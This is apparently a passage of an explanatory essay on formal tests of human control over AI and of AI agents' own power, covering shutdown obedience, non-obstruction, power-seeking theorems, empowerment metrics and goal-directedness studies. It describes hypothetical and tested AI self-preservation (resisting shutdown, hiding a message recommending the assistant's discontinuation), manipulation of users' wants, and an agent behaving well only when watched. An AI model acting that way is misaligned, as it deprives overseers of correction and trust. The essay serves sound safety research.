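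The traveller can also have power without a response incentive, because real assistants aren't always optimal. An assistant trained when she wanted each seat equally often might keep following the signal after her tastes changed, and the dependence would still be 0.6. Conversely, an optimal assistant might request the right seat every time from an airline that reassigns seats at the gate, so her want would affect the request but not where she sits.

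### Responding in the wrong direction

An airline that charges for seat changes might reward the assistant for booking the seat she doesn't want. If she is equally likely to want either seat, the assistant earns the most reward by booking the opposite of what the signal indicates. She then gets the seat she wants only 20 per cent of the time, and the dependence is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

Her want still has a response incentive, since the definition requires only that the decision change when her want does. The diagram is also the same, because an arrow from her want to the reward doesn't show whether the assistant is rewarded for pleasing her or for thwarting her. So when users' wants have a response incentive, we still need to check the reward function before concluding that users are in control.

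### Instructions that override the assistant

The traveller might also be able to change the seat herself, with an instruction that overrides whatever the assistant booked. We can call an outcome *counterfactually controllable* if a different instruction from the person would have changed it, with the background facts held fixed. The phrase doesn't seem to have an established definition, though researchers have defined several closely related ideas.

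With the override, the seat is controllable even if the assistant always books the window. But the seat depends on what she wants only if she checks the booking and corrects it when it's wrong. If she checks half of her bookings, she gets the aisle on half of the trips when she wants it. The chance of a window seat is then 1 if she wants it and 0.5 if she doesn't, so the dependence is 0.5. If she never checks, the dependence is 0, even though the override works.

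Dependence can also exist without controllability. If the assistant follows the signal but accepts no instructions, the dependence of her seat on what she wants is still 0.6. She would have some power over her seat but no way to correct a mistake.

Running an AI system again with a different instruction doesn't reliably show whether the instruction made a difference, because the second run also redraws chance events, such as the random choices a language model makes when it generates text. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses this for language-model agents with a structural causal model. The method infers the background conditions of the original run, keeps them fixed, and changes only the prompt. In tests on controlling a 5G phone network, it predicted what the agent would have reported more accurately than running the agent again did. It can also produce a small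 set of possible reports, with a guarantee of how often at least one of them is close to the truth. However, it relies on a learned simulator of the network, so its predictions may be wrong if the simulator is wrong about how the network reacts.

### Carey and Everitt's tests of human control

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines related tests for the instruction to shut down. In its model, an AI system acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the system acts again. The paper's example is a chat bot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might talk a user out of leaving, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window.

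Let H = 0 mean that the person asks for shutdown, and S = 0 that the system has shut down, along with any other systems it has created. A system is *obedient* if

P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) = 1

The intervention matters because a bot could charm its users so much that they never ask it to stop. It would never have disobeyed a request, but we wouldn't know whether it would stop if asked.

Obedience doesn't help a person who fails to ask for shutdown when she should. Carey and Everitt call her *vigilant* if she asks for shutdown whenever she should expect, from what she can observe, to be better off with the system off. A system could still keep a vigilant user from asking by making itself indispensable. Suppose it has become the only place where she keeps her records, so that letting it continue is worth −5 to her and shutting it down is worth −20. She would rightly let it continue. Carey and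 Everitt therefore also require *caution*, meaning that shutting the system down leaves her with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, is cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the person can then expect a utility of at least 0. This guarantee applies only to that person and that interaction, so the same system might be instructable with an attentive user but not with a tired one.

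A *shutdown aligned* system instead shuts down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to, whether or not she actually asks. The chat bot can do this perversely, by manipulating users into asking for the opposite of what would suit them and then doing the opposite of what they ask. It then keeps talking to people who would benefit from more conversation and shuts down for the others.

This bot scores well on the dependence test because the outcome follows what each user values, as Goldman's conditionals require. But it is hard to say that the users are in control when the bot does the opposite of every request. The two tests compare different wants. The bot responds correctly to a user's wanting to talk or wanting to stop, but she may also want it to follow her instructions.

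*Non-obstruction*, an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner, adds roughly a test of whether the system would still obey if the person changed her mind. The formal version changes the person's utility function and the way she gives instructions, keeps the AI's policy fixed, and checks that she does at least as well as she would if the system shut down. Suppose the chat bot's users came to want only obedience and gave the same instructions as before. Their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 from shutting the bot down, so the bot is obstructive even though it is shutdown aligned.

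Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves the person vigilant. The theorem is limited to these changes because someone who changes her mind may also stop paying attention, and an obedient system can't act on a request she doesn't make.

For the traveller and her assistant, the tests compare as follows:

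| Test | What one changes | What stays fixed | Does direction matter? | Does it assume an optimal AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her power over the outcome | Her want | The want's causes and the AI's policy | Yes | No |
| Response incentive on her want | Her want | Background factors and the AI's policy | No | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive on her want | The AI's decision, only as it affects her want | The decision's other effects | No | Yes |
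| Counterfactual controllability | Her instruction | Background facts and the AI's policy | No | No |
| Obedience | Her instruction, set to shutdown | Background facts and the AI's policy | Yes | No |
| Non-obstruction | Her utility function and how she gives instructions | The AI's policy | Yes | No |

Obedience and non-obstruction are about behaviour, so one can test them without knowing what the AI is trying to do or how it works inside. Considering only behaviour also limits them. A shutdown instructable system may still manipulate people about things other than shutdown, if it does enough good to make up for the manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

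It is also unclear how to build such a system. They propose maximising an ordinary reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, and designers who knew that could mostly do without instructions. They also examine *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI learns what a person values by observing her. The AI can ignore her instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs about her. For example, if the booking assistant wrongly believed that she wanted the window on 90 per cent of trips, it would disregard every sign that she wanted the aisle, and she would get the right seat only half the time.

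### Counting the goals a person could reach

An alternative is to give the AI the task of increasing people's power, whatever they happen to want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a score that considers each goal a person might have. For each one, it takes the probability that she would attain the goal if she had it. The probabilities are then squared and summed:

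power = log₂(sum of the squared probabilities)

The result is measured in bits. Someone who can attain either of two goals with certainty has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and each doubling of the number of such goals adds another bit. The exponent doesn't have to be 2, but it must be above 1 for the AI to prefer giving people reliable options.

For the traveller, the two goals are the window and the aisle:

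| Assistant's policy | Success if both wants are equally common | Success if she wants the window 90% of the time | Dependence | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Always book the window | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.64 |

The last two columns don't change with how often she wants each seat. An assistant that maximised her power would follow the signal even if she almost always wanted the window, and she would get the seat she wanted on 80 per cent of trips instead of 90. That loss seems large for a choice of plane seat but reasonable for, say, a choice of medical treatment.

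A positive score shows that her wants influence which seat she gets. If they had no influence, the probabilities of the window and the aisle would add up to 1, so their squares would add up to at most 1 and the score couldn't exceed 0. But her wants can have influence even when the score is negative. If the signal were right 60 per cent of the time, the dependence would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the score log₂(0.36 + 0.36) = −0.47. The score depends on reliability as well as influence, which is also why always booking the window scores higher than tossing a coin, though neither depends on what she wants.

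Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the logarithm and the power law from a list of axioms. Under one axiom, a person gains power when some of her ability shifts from a goal she is unlikely to attain to one she is more likely to attain. If her chances of getting a window seat and an aisle seat on request changed from 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.7, her score would rise slightly, although the dependence would stay at 0.6.

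The 2026 version also requires only that the goals together cover every possible state of the world, so goals can overlap and luck can again count as power. If the goals were "a window seat", "an aisle seat" and "any seat", an assistant that always booked the window would achieve two of them for certain and give the traveller a full bit of power. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of goals, which Heitzig and Potham list among the things that could go wrong.

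The AI does not guess what a person wants. In a small simulated world, a robot trained on the 2025 objective shared a grid with a human stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It did this because the human could then reach more squares, without inferring which square the human was trying to reach. Neither paper tests the idea with real people.

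The score also gives an AI a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay lowers the value of reaching the goal by 1 per cent. If the AI obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, her discounted chance rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because it would cause more restarts and delay.

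A less attractive consequence is that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. This would make it disobedient by Carey and Everitt's definition. Giving people more power in general can therefore conflict with letting them stop a particular machine. If the robot is right about how useful it is, people would lose a lot by destroying it, but they might want to correct that very judgement.

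### Power that shrinks without any change in success

Instead of booking the seat, an assistant could advise the traveller which one to book. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that she can still lose power this way, even though she can ignore the advice. In his model, a person follows the advice on a certain share of occasions and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can raise that share. He measures her power by the value she could guarantee herself whatever the adviser said, if the share stayed at its current level.

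Suppose she starts by following the advice on 20 per cent of trips, and each exchange closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance. After ten exchanges she follows it on 72 per cent of trips (1 − 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰). If she always picks the right seat when she decides for herself, the success rate she can guarantee falls from 80 to 28 per cent. With a perfect adviser, she would still get the seat she wanted every time.

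The ordinary dependence test would miss this loss, because the perfect adviser would recommend the other seat if she wanted it. Oberman assumes the worst adviser, in line with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person never harms them. The dependence test measures her power under the adviser she has, and the guarantee shows how much of that power she would keep if the company changed the adviser.

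Oberman proves that more reliance never increases this guarantee, whatever the person wants, if the adviser can recommend anything she could have done herself. An adviser rewarded for approval in each exchange will build up reliance only if enough exchanges remain to make the effort worthwhile. In one of his examples, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A test in short sessions could therefore miss the problem. Making the adviser forget users soon enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much of the guarantee users can lose. But the model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who takes the recommended turn as a sign of traffic ahead and chooses a third route.

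An assistant can also reduce the power of people it doesn't serve. Suppose a colleague always sits beside the traveller and used to choose his seat first. Now the assistant guesses which seat she wants, books it for her, and books him the other one. He still sits by the window on about half of their trips, so both seats are still possible, but his choices no longer affect which one he gets.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) argues that measures of which states remain reachable can miss such a loss. It instead uses *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens later. The colleague's empowerment over his seat falls from 1 bit to 0. Empowerment measures how much outcomes depend on a person's actions, not whether the person gets what they want. It is the same whether an assistant does what someone asks or reliably does the opposite, because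 the person's actions are equally informative in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham account for bystanders by giving extra weight to people with little power, and a parameter controls how much. At one setting, no number of new options for one other person can offset taking away someone's last choice between two options, but enough new options for two other people can. To protect one person against any gains to a million others, the parameter would have to be about twenty times as high.

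### Changing what the person wants

So far the assistant has taken the traveller's wants as given. Suppose it can also message her before each trip to praise the view from the window. Without the message, she would want the window on half of her trips and the aisle on the other half. The message changes her mind on 80 per cent of the aisle trips, so she now wants the window on 50 + 40 = 90 trips out of 100.

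The assistant can now book the window every time and be right 90 per cent of the time, up from 80 per cent without the message. If her wants were what they would have been without the message, the same bookings would be right only 50 per cent of the time. So the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her want. She reports that she nearly always gets the seat she wants, but by her original wants she gets it only half the time, and what she wants has no effect on the booking.

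In this example the incentive comes from poor information. If the signal were right 95 per cent of the time, the assistant would follow it and be right just as often with or without the message. Carey and colleagues quote a similar worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system that selects content on social media "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Even a better signal wouldn't protect her if the company also made more money from window seats.

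A more direct remedy is to reward the assistant for matching what she wanted before the message, as Everitt and colleagues would reward a recommender for the clicks it could expect from users' original opinions. The assistant then gains nothing by sending the message. The drawback is that people also change their minds for good reasons. If she did so unprompted on 10 per cent of trips, an assistant following a signal that correctly showed her earlier want 80 per cent of the time would match her present want on only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of trips.

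There is much less formal work on this than on power with fixed wants. Oberman leaves it for future research. Heitzig and Potham's score mostly avoids the problem, because it counts every possible goal and an AI can't raise it merely by making people want what they already get. But they acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped people coordinate and so reach more of their goals.

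*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI assistants. It counts a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her perception of reality is distorted, or her value judgements or actions are inauthentic. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and an assistant could put unconscious pressure on her to prioritize the economy over the environment, or the reverse. A change in what people do isn't enough to count as disempowerment, since most technology is meant to change what people do.

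This definition covers cases that would pass the dependence test. If the assistant talked her into supporting the development and then helped her write to the council, the letter would say what she wanted. She would have full power over it, and the assistant would have had power over it through her. But the study is about what happens to people, not what they are capable of. For privacy reasons, it also looks at one conversation at a time, and it is hard to tell from a single transcript whether she would have reached the same view anyway.

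A company could measure the effect more directly by withholding the assistant's message from a random half of trips and asking the traveller before each trip which seat she wants. She would want the window on about 50 per cent of trips without the message and 90 per cent of trips with it. This experiment would be harder to run on opinions about a forest, because once someone has changed her mind, the next conversation doesn't start from her original view. Researchers would have to compare different people instead, and follow them for long enough to see whether the change lasted.

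## Testing an AI agent's own power by changing its objective

The tests of the traveller's power change what she wants and keep the booking assistant's objective fixed. Measuring the assistant's own power means changing its objective, the reward or utility function it pursues, and keeping her preferences fixed. The assistant has power over her seat if she would have got a different one had it pursued a different objective. If the airline has only one seat left, the assistant has no such power. Napel and Widgrén, and Görlach and Motz, ask the same question about a player in a game, and can simply write different preferences into the model. With a real AI system, somebody first has to decide what counts as changing the objective, and when to change it.

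### The objective as a variable

A causal influence diagram has no variable for the agent's objective. Its utility node holds the amount of reward the agent gets, so setting that node to 1 from outside would give the agent a reward without changing what it is rewarded for. Changing the objective requires changing the equation that turns outcomes into rewards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this possible by pairing every variable with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its direct causes. The utility node's mechanism variable represents the agent's objective, and the decision node's represents its policy.

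Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It goes left or right, but the squares are icy and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching it. Its chances are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

So the mouse goes right. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Moving the cheese changes which positions have high utility, so it affects the mouse's position as a change of objective would. The graph therefore has an arrow from the utility's mechanism variable to the policy, although the ordinary arrows run the other way, from choice to position to utility.

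When the mouse is rewarded for reaching the right-hand square, it ends up there 75 per cent of the time. When it is rewarded for reaching the left-hand square, it ends up on the right only 25 per cent of the time. The difference, 0.5, is its power over where it ends up. On ice that made it slip half the time, its power would be 0. If it slipped three times in four and knew it, it would go left in order to end up on the right, and its power would be 0.5 again. The leader of the hostile crowd did the same when she ordered the opposite of what she wanted.

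Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent has much in common with Nagel's definition of power. For them, roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Like Nagel, they look for a causal link that starts from a preference, and they find it by changing something and seeing what follows. Neither definition requires orders, conscious intentions or even a mind.

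Nagel's definition of power requires what an agent wants to affect the outcome, while the test for agency requires only that it affect the agent's policy. A mouse on ice that makes it slip half the time has no power over its position, but it still counts as an agent because its policy would respond to a change in its objective if the ice were less slippery.

The test also separates what an agent values for its own sake from what is useful to it. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If an experimenter cut the link between position and cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position has only instrumental value.

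### Before or after training

The mouse can learn that the cheese has moved, but many AI systems stop learning once training ends. If a company trained a recommender to maximise clicks and then rewrote the reward function, the recommender would keep choosing the same posts. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't generally count a trained policy as an agent by itself, though they do count the policy together with the process that trained it. They treat a thermostat the same way. It wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

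"If the AI had a different objective" can mean that the developers had trained the system on another reward, or that somebody changed the reward today. The posts the recommender shows depend on its objective only in the first sense, so a claim about its power has to specify when the objective would have been different. The developers who choose the reward also have power over the posts, which they exercise through the system, as a master might choose crops through his slave.

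Some systems do respond to new objectives after training, including language models that take their goals from a prompt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use *retargetability* to mean the range of changes in utility that a system adapts to.

An agent's objective can itself have causes. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, proposes rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the company trains its click predictor on past users, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictor, then the objective, and finally the policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, although the diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of graphical analysis can be trusted only when the agents' policies are the only mechanisms that anything in the model alters.

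### Averaging over many objectives

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) measure how well an agent could do under many different objectives. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between them and a reward for each state. Apart from two adjustments, a state's power is the best value an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many reward functions.

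Suppose a room has three doors, each leading to a different outcome where the agent then stays. The rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent chooses the door with the largest reward. The probability that all three rewards are below x is x³, which makes the average of the largest 3/4. For n doors the average is n ÷ (n + 1):

| Outcomes the agent can reach | Average best reward |
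|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 |

The adjustments deal with time. If each step counts for 90 per cent of the one before, the agent collects an average of 0.5 for starting in the room and 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.81 × 0.75 + … = 6.75 afterwards, or 7.25 in all. Turner and colleagues subtract the 0.5, since the agent has no control over where it starts, and multiply the rest by (1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.9 = 1/9, which gives 0.75 again. Without this rescaling, the total would grow without limit as the 90 per cent rose towards 100.

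Turner and colleagues use the measure to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power. If a fourth door leads only to shutdown, and its reward is drawn in the same way as the others, the largest reward is behind one of the other three doors three times in four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most objectives. More generally, they prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. But the result depends on which objectives are considered. If they all rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest possible score.

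### What the average leaves out

A room with one door scores 1/2, although an agent in it can't affect anything. The townsman who had no vote but got his way half the time also scored 1/2, because the score includes what someone would get by luck. Subtracting that leaves 0 for a room with one door and 1/4 for a room with three. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a measure proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), avoids this problem because it is zero for any variable the agent can't influence.

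The average also doesn't show whether this agent's actual objective makes a difference. Suppose its objective gives outcomes A, B and C rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so it chooses A. It would also have chosen A with rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, but it would have chosen B with rewards of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. Two objectives drawn at random lead to different outcomes two-thirds of the time. That fraction measures *ex ante* power, but it doesn't show whether a particular change of objective would have changed the outcome. The measure also assumes that the agent finds its best option, though an agent that never learned to open door B can't get B.

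Finally, other people may respond to the agent's objective. Suppose the operators can see what the objective rewards and always lock the door the agent most prefers. The agent then gets the second-largest of three rewards, which averages 1/2, the same as in a room with one door. Its objective still affects where it goes, because changing how it ranks the doors would often change its second choice. Turner and colleagues keep the environment's rules the same for every reward function, so their score for the room would stay at 3/4. Napel and Widgrén's point about Gaddafi also applies to the agent, since what it can do may depend on what others believe it wants.

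### Incentive without power, and power without incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, with its objective held fixed, its influence on that variable changes its utility. Testing the agent's power over the variable requires changing the objective and checking whether the variable changes. An agent can have either the incentive or the power without the other.

Suppose an AI system controls the sluice gate of a reservoir, and its objective rewards a high water level. It keeps the gate closed because opening it would lower the water level and, with it, the system's reward. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the water level. But the engineers inspect its objective before they switch it on, and if the objective rewarded anything else, they would use an older controller that also keeps the level high. The level would be the same whatever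 the system's objective, so the system has no power over it.

The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is the opposite case. Suppose the company has trained its click predictor properly, so that the recommender has no incentive to influence a user's mood. It shows him calm posts, and he stays calm. If its objective had rewarded making him angry, it would have shown him angry posts, and he would have become angry. The recommender therefore has power over his mood, although only what Nagel would call potential power. The redesign removed the incentive but not the power, so the recommender could still influence his mood if somebody later changed its objective.

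A harder case is a delivery robot that needs a charged battery whether its objective is to deliver medicine or post. It has an instrumental control incentive on the battery under both objectives and charges it under both, so a researcher who compared only those two would find that the battery's charge doesn't depend on the objective. She would have to include an objective that rewarded a flat battery to discover that the robot controls the charge. Similarly, if an AI system would acquire money, computing power or anything else useful for almost any purpose under every ordinary objective, a researcher who compares only those objectives will miss its power over them.

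### Giving language-model agents different goals

In principle, researchers can test an agent's power simply by giving it one goal in some runs and another in the rest, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the outcomes. With language models, they usually set the goal in the prompt. Most existing studies vary something close to the goal, or measure how well an agent pursues it, so they provide only part of the answer.

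Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out what the model was able to do, the researchers separately asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated equally well during the larger task.

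Most models did worse than their abilities allowed. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only a step towards building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness depends on the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

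Those prompts change how hard a model tries, while the goal stays the same. But the score helps to predict what changing the goal would do. Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 cm high, and a researcher asks for the tallest two-block tower in half the runs and the shortest in the other half. Random towers average 16 cm, and the best possible answers are 19 and 13. The results for three imaginary agents would be:

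| Agent | Goal-directedness | Average when asked for the tallest | Average when asked for the shortest | Dependence on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, and uses its ability fully | 1 | 19 cm | 13 cm | 6 cm |
| Able, but makes half the possible gain | 0.5 | 17.5 cm | 14.5 cm | 3 cm |
| Measures badly, but does its best | 1 | 18 cm | 14 cm | 4 cm |

Power depends on both ability and goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues divide by ability, which is right for measuring how far an agent pursues its goal but would be wrong for measuring the agent's power.

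Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to varying the goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through walled grids to a goal square. In one comparison, they swapped the start and the goal without moving the walls. The model did about equally well both ways, so where it ended up depended on where the goal was. It did worse on grids that were larger or had more walls.

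But the model's route didn't depend only on its stated goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in the grid with no door to open, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only those runs might conclude that the model's goal was to collect keys.

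The largest of these studies is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested 23 language models in 11 settings where a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers collected over 600,000 samples. They varied 12 features of each setting randomly and independently of one another, which rules out hidden common causes of a feature and the model's behavior. The features included whether the prompt gave the model a goal and whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted.

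The features with the largest effects included giving the model a goal, creating a conflict, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a lot. Another feature, whether the forbidden action would achieve its purpose, resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, but it wasn't among those with the largest effects.

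The study compares having a goal with having none, not one goal with another. It also records only what the model did, and hiding a message does not ensure that the assistant stays in service. The study is therefore better evidence of how goals affect actions than of power over outcomes.

### Is the stated goal the real objective?

A goal in a prompt is an instruction, and a model may also have objectives from its training. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring blocks carefully. If a model ignores a new prompt, its own objective may be controlling the outcome, but if it follows every prompt, the experiment mainly shows the power of whoever writes the prompts. To measure the power that comes from training, researchers would have to train otherwise identical copies on different objectives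 and compare the outcomes, which is much more expensive than editing a prompt.

Earlier instructions can also persist. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, to tell the agents to minimise emissions for the next 10 steps. Throughout, the agents were under pressure to abandon their current goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. They may not have registered the change, or may have given more weight to their earlier actions. The new goal made little difference to their behaviour, but the earlier goal may have made a large one. A researcher could check this by giving other agents the emissions goal from the start.

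Asking an agent for its goal provides useful evidence, but it isn't a substitute for changing the goal and watching what happens. A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language-model agents describes asking agents for their goal at the end of runs in which the goal had changed. Agents whose behaviour had drifted generally also stated a drifted goal, but the match wasn't perfect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted in very similar ways, yet GPT-4o stated a goal at odds with its instructions less often.

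### Weak agents, tuned tests and good behaviour

An agent's limited ability can hide its objective. An agent lost in a large maze ends up in much the same places whatever its goal, so the experiment shows no dependence. This result fairly measures the agent's present power but is poor evidence about its objective, which may start to affect outcomes once the agent improves. To separate ability from objective, Arghal and colleagues trained simple classifiers that recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the model's map, the map is more likely at fault than the objective.

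Researchers can also create an apparent effect by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost none of the behaviour they wanted to study, and had to adjust their settings to produce it. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a goal and rewrites the scenario twenty times until the agent misbehaves in 3 of 10 runs. She then removes the goal and sees no misbehaviour in 10 more runs. The goal may have had no effect, because she chose the one version in which the agent happened to misbehave with the goal present. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

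The hardest problem is an agent that behaves differently when tested. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that serves those goals. Suppose a purchasing agent's objective is secretly to favour supplier Y, but it expects its developers to retrain it if they find out. During tests it buys from X, as an agent with the intended objective would, so the results show no dependence on the objective. This is in a sense correct, because the agent has no power to favour Y and keep its objective while the developers are watching, but it gains that power when they stop. Testers can reveal some of this hidden dependence by varying whether the agent has reason to expect human review, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, provided that the agent believes the scenario.

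It may also be unclear whose objective to change. If five copies of a model decide loan applications by majority vote and always agree, changing one copy's objective won't change any decision, but retraining the model would change all five copies' objectives. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, consider the less obvious case in which several simpler agents unintentionally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually. They count a group as an agent when its joint actions are well described as rational and goal-directed. Changing one member's objective might then reveal very little about the group's power.
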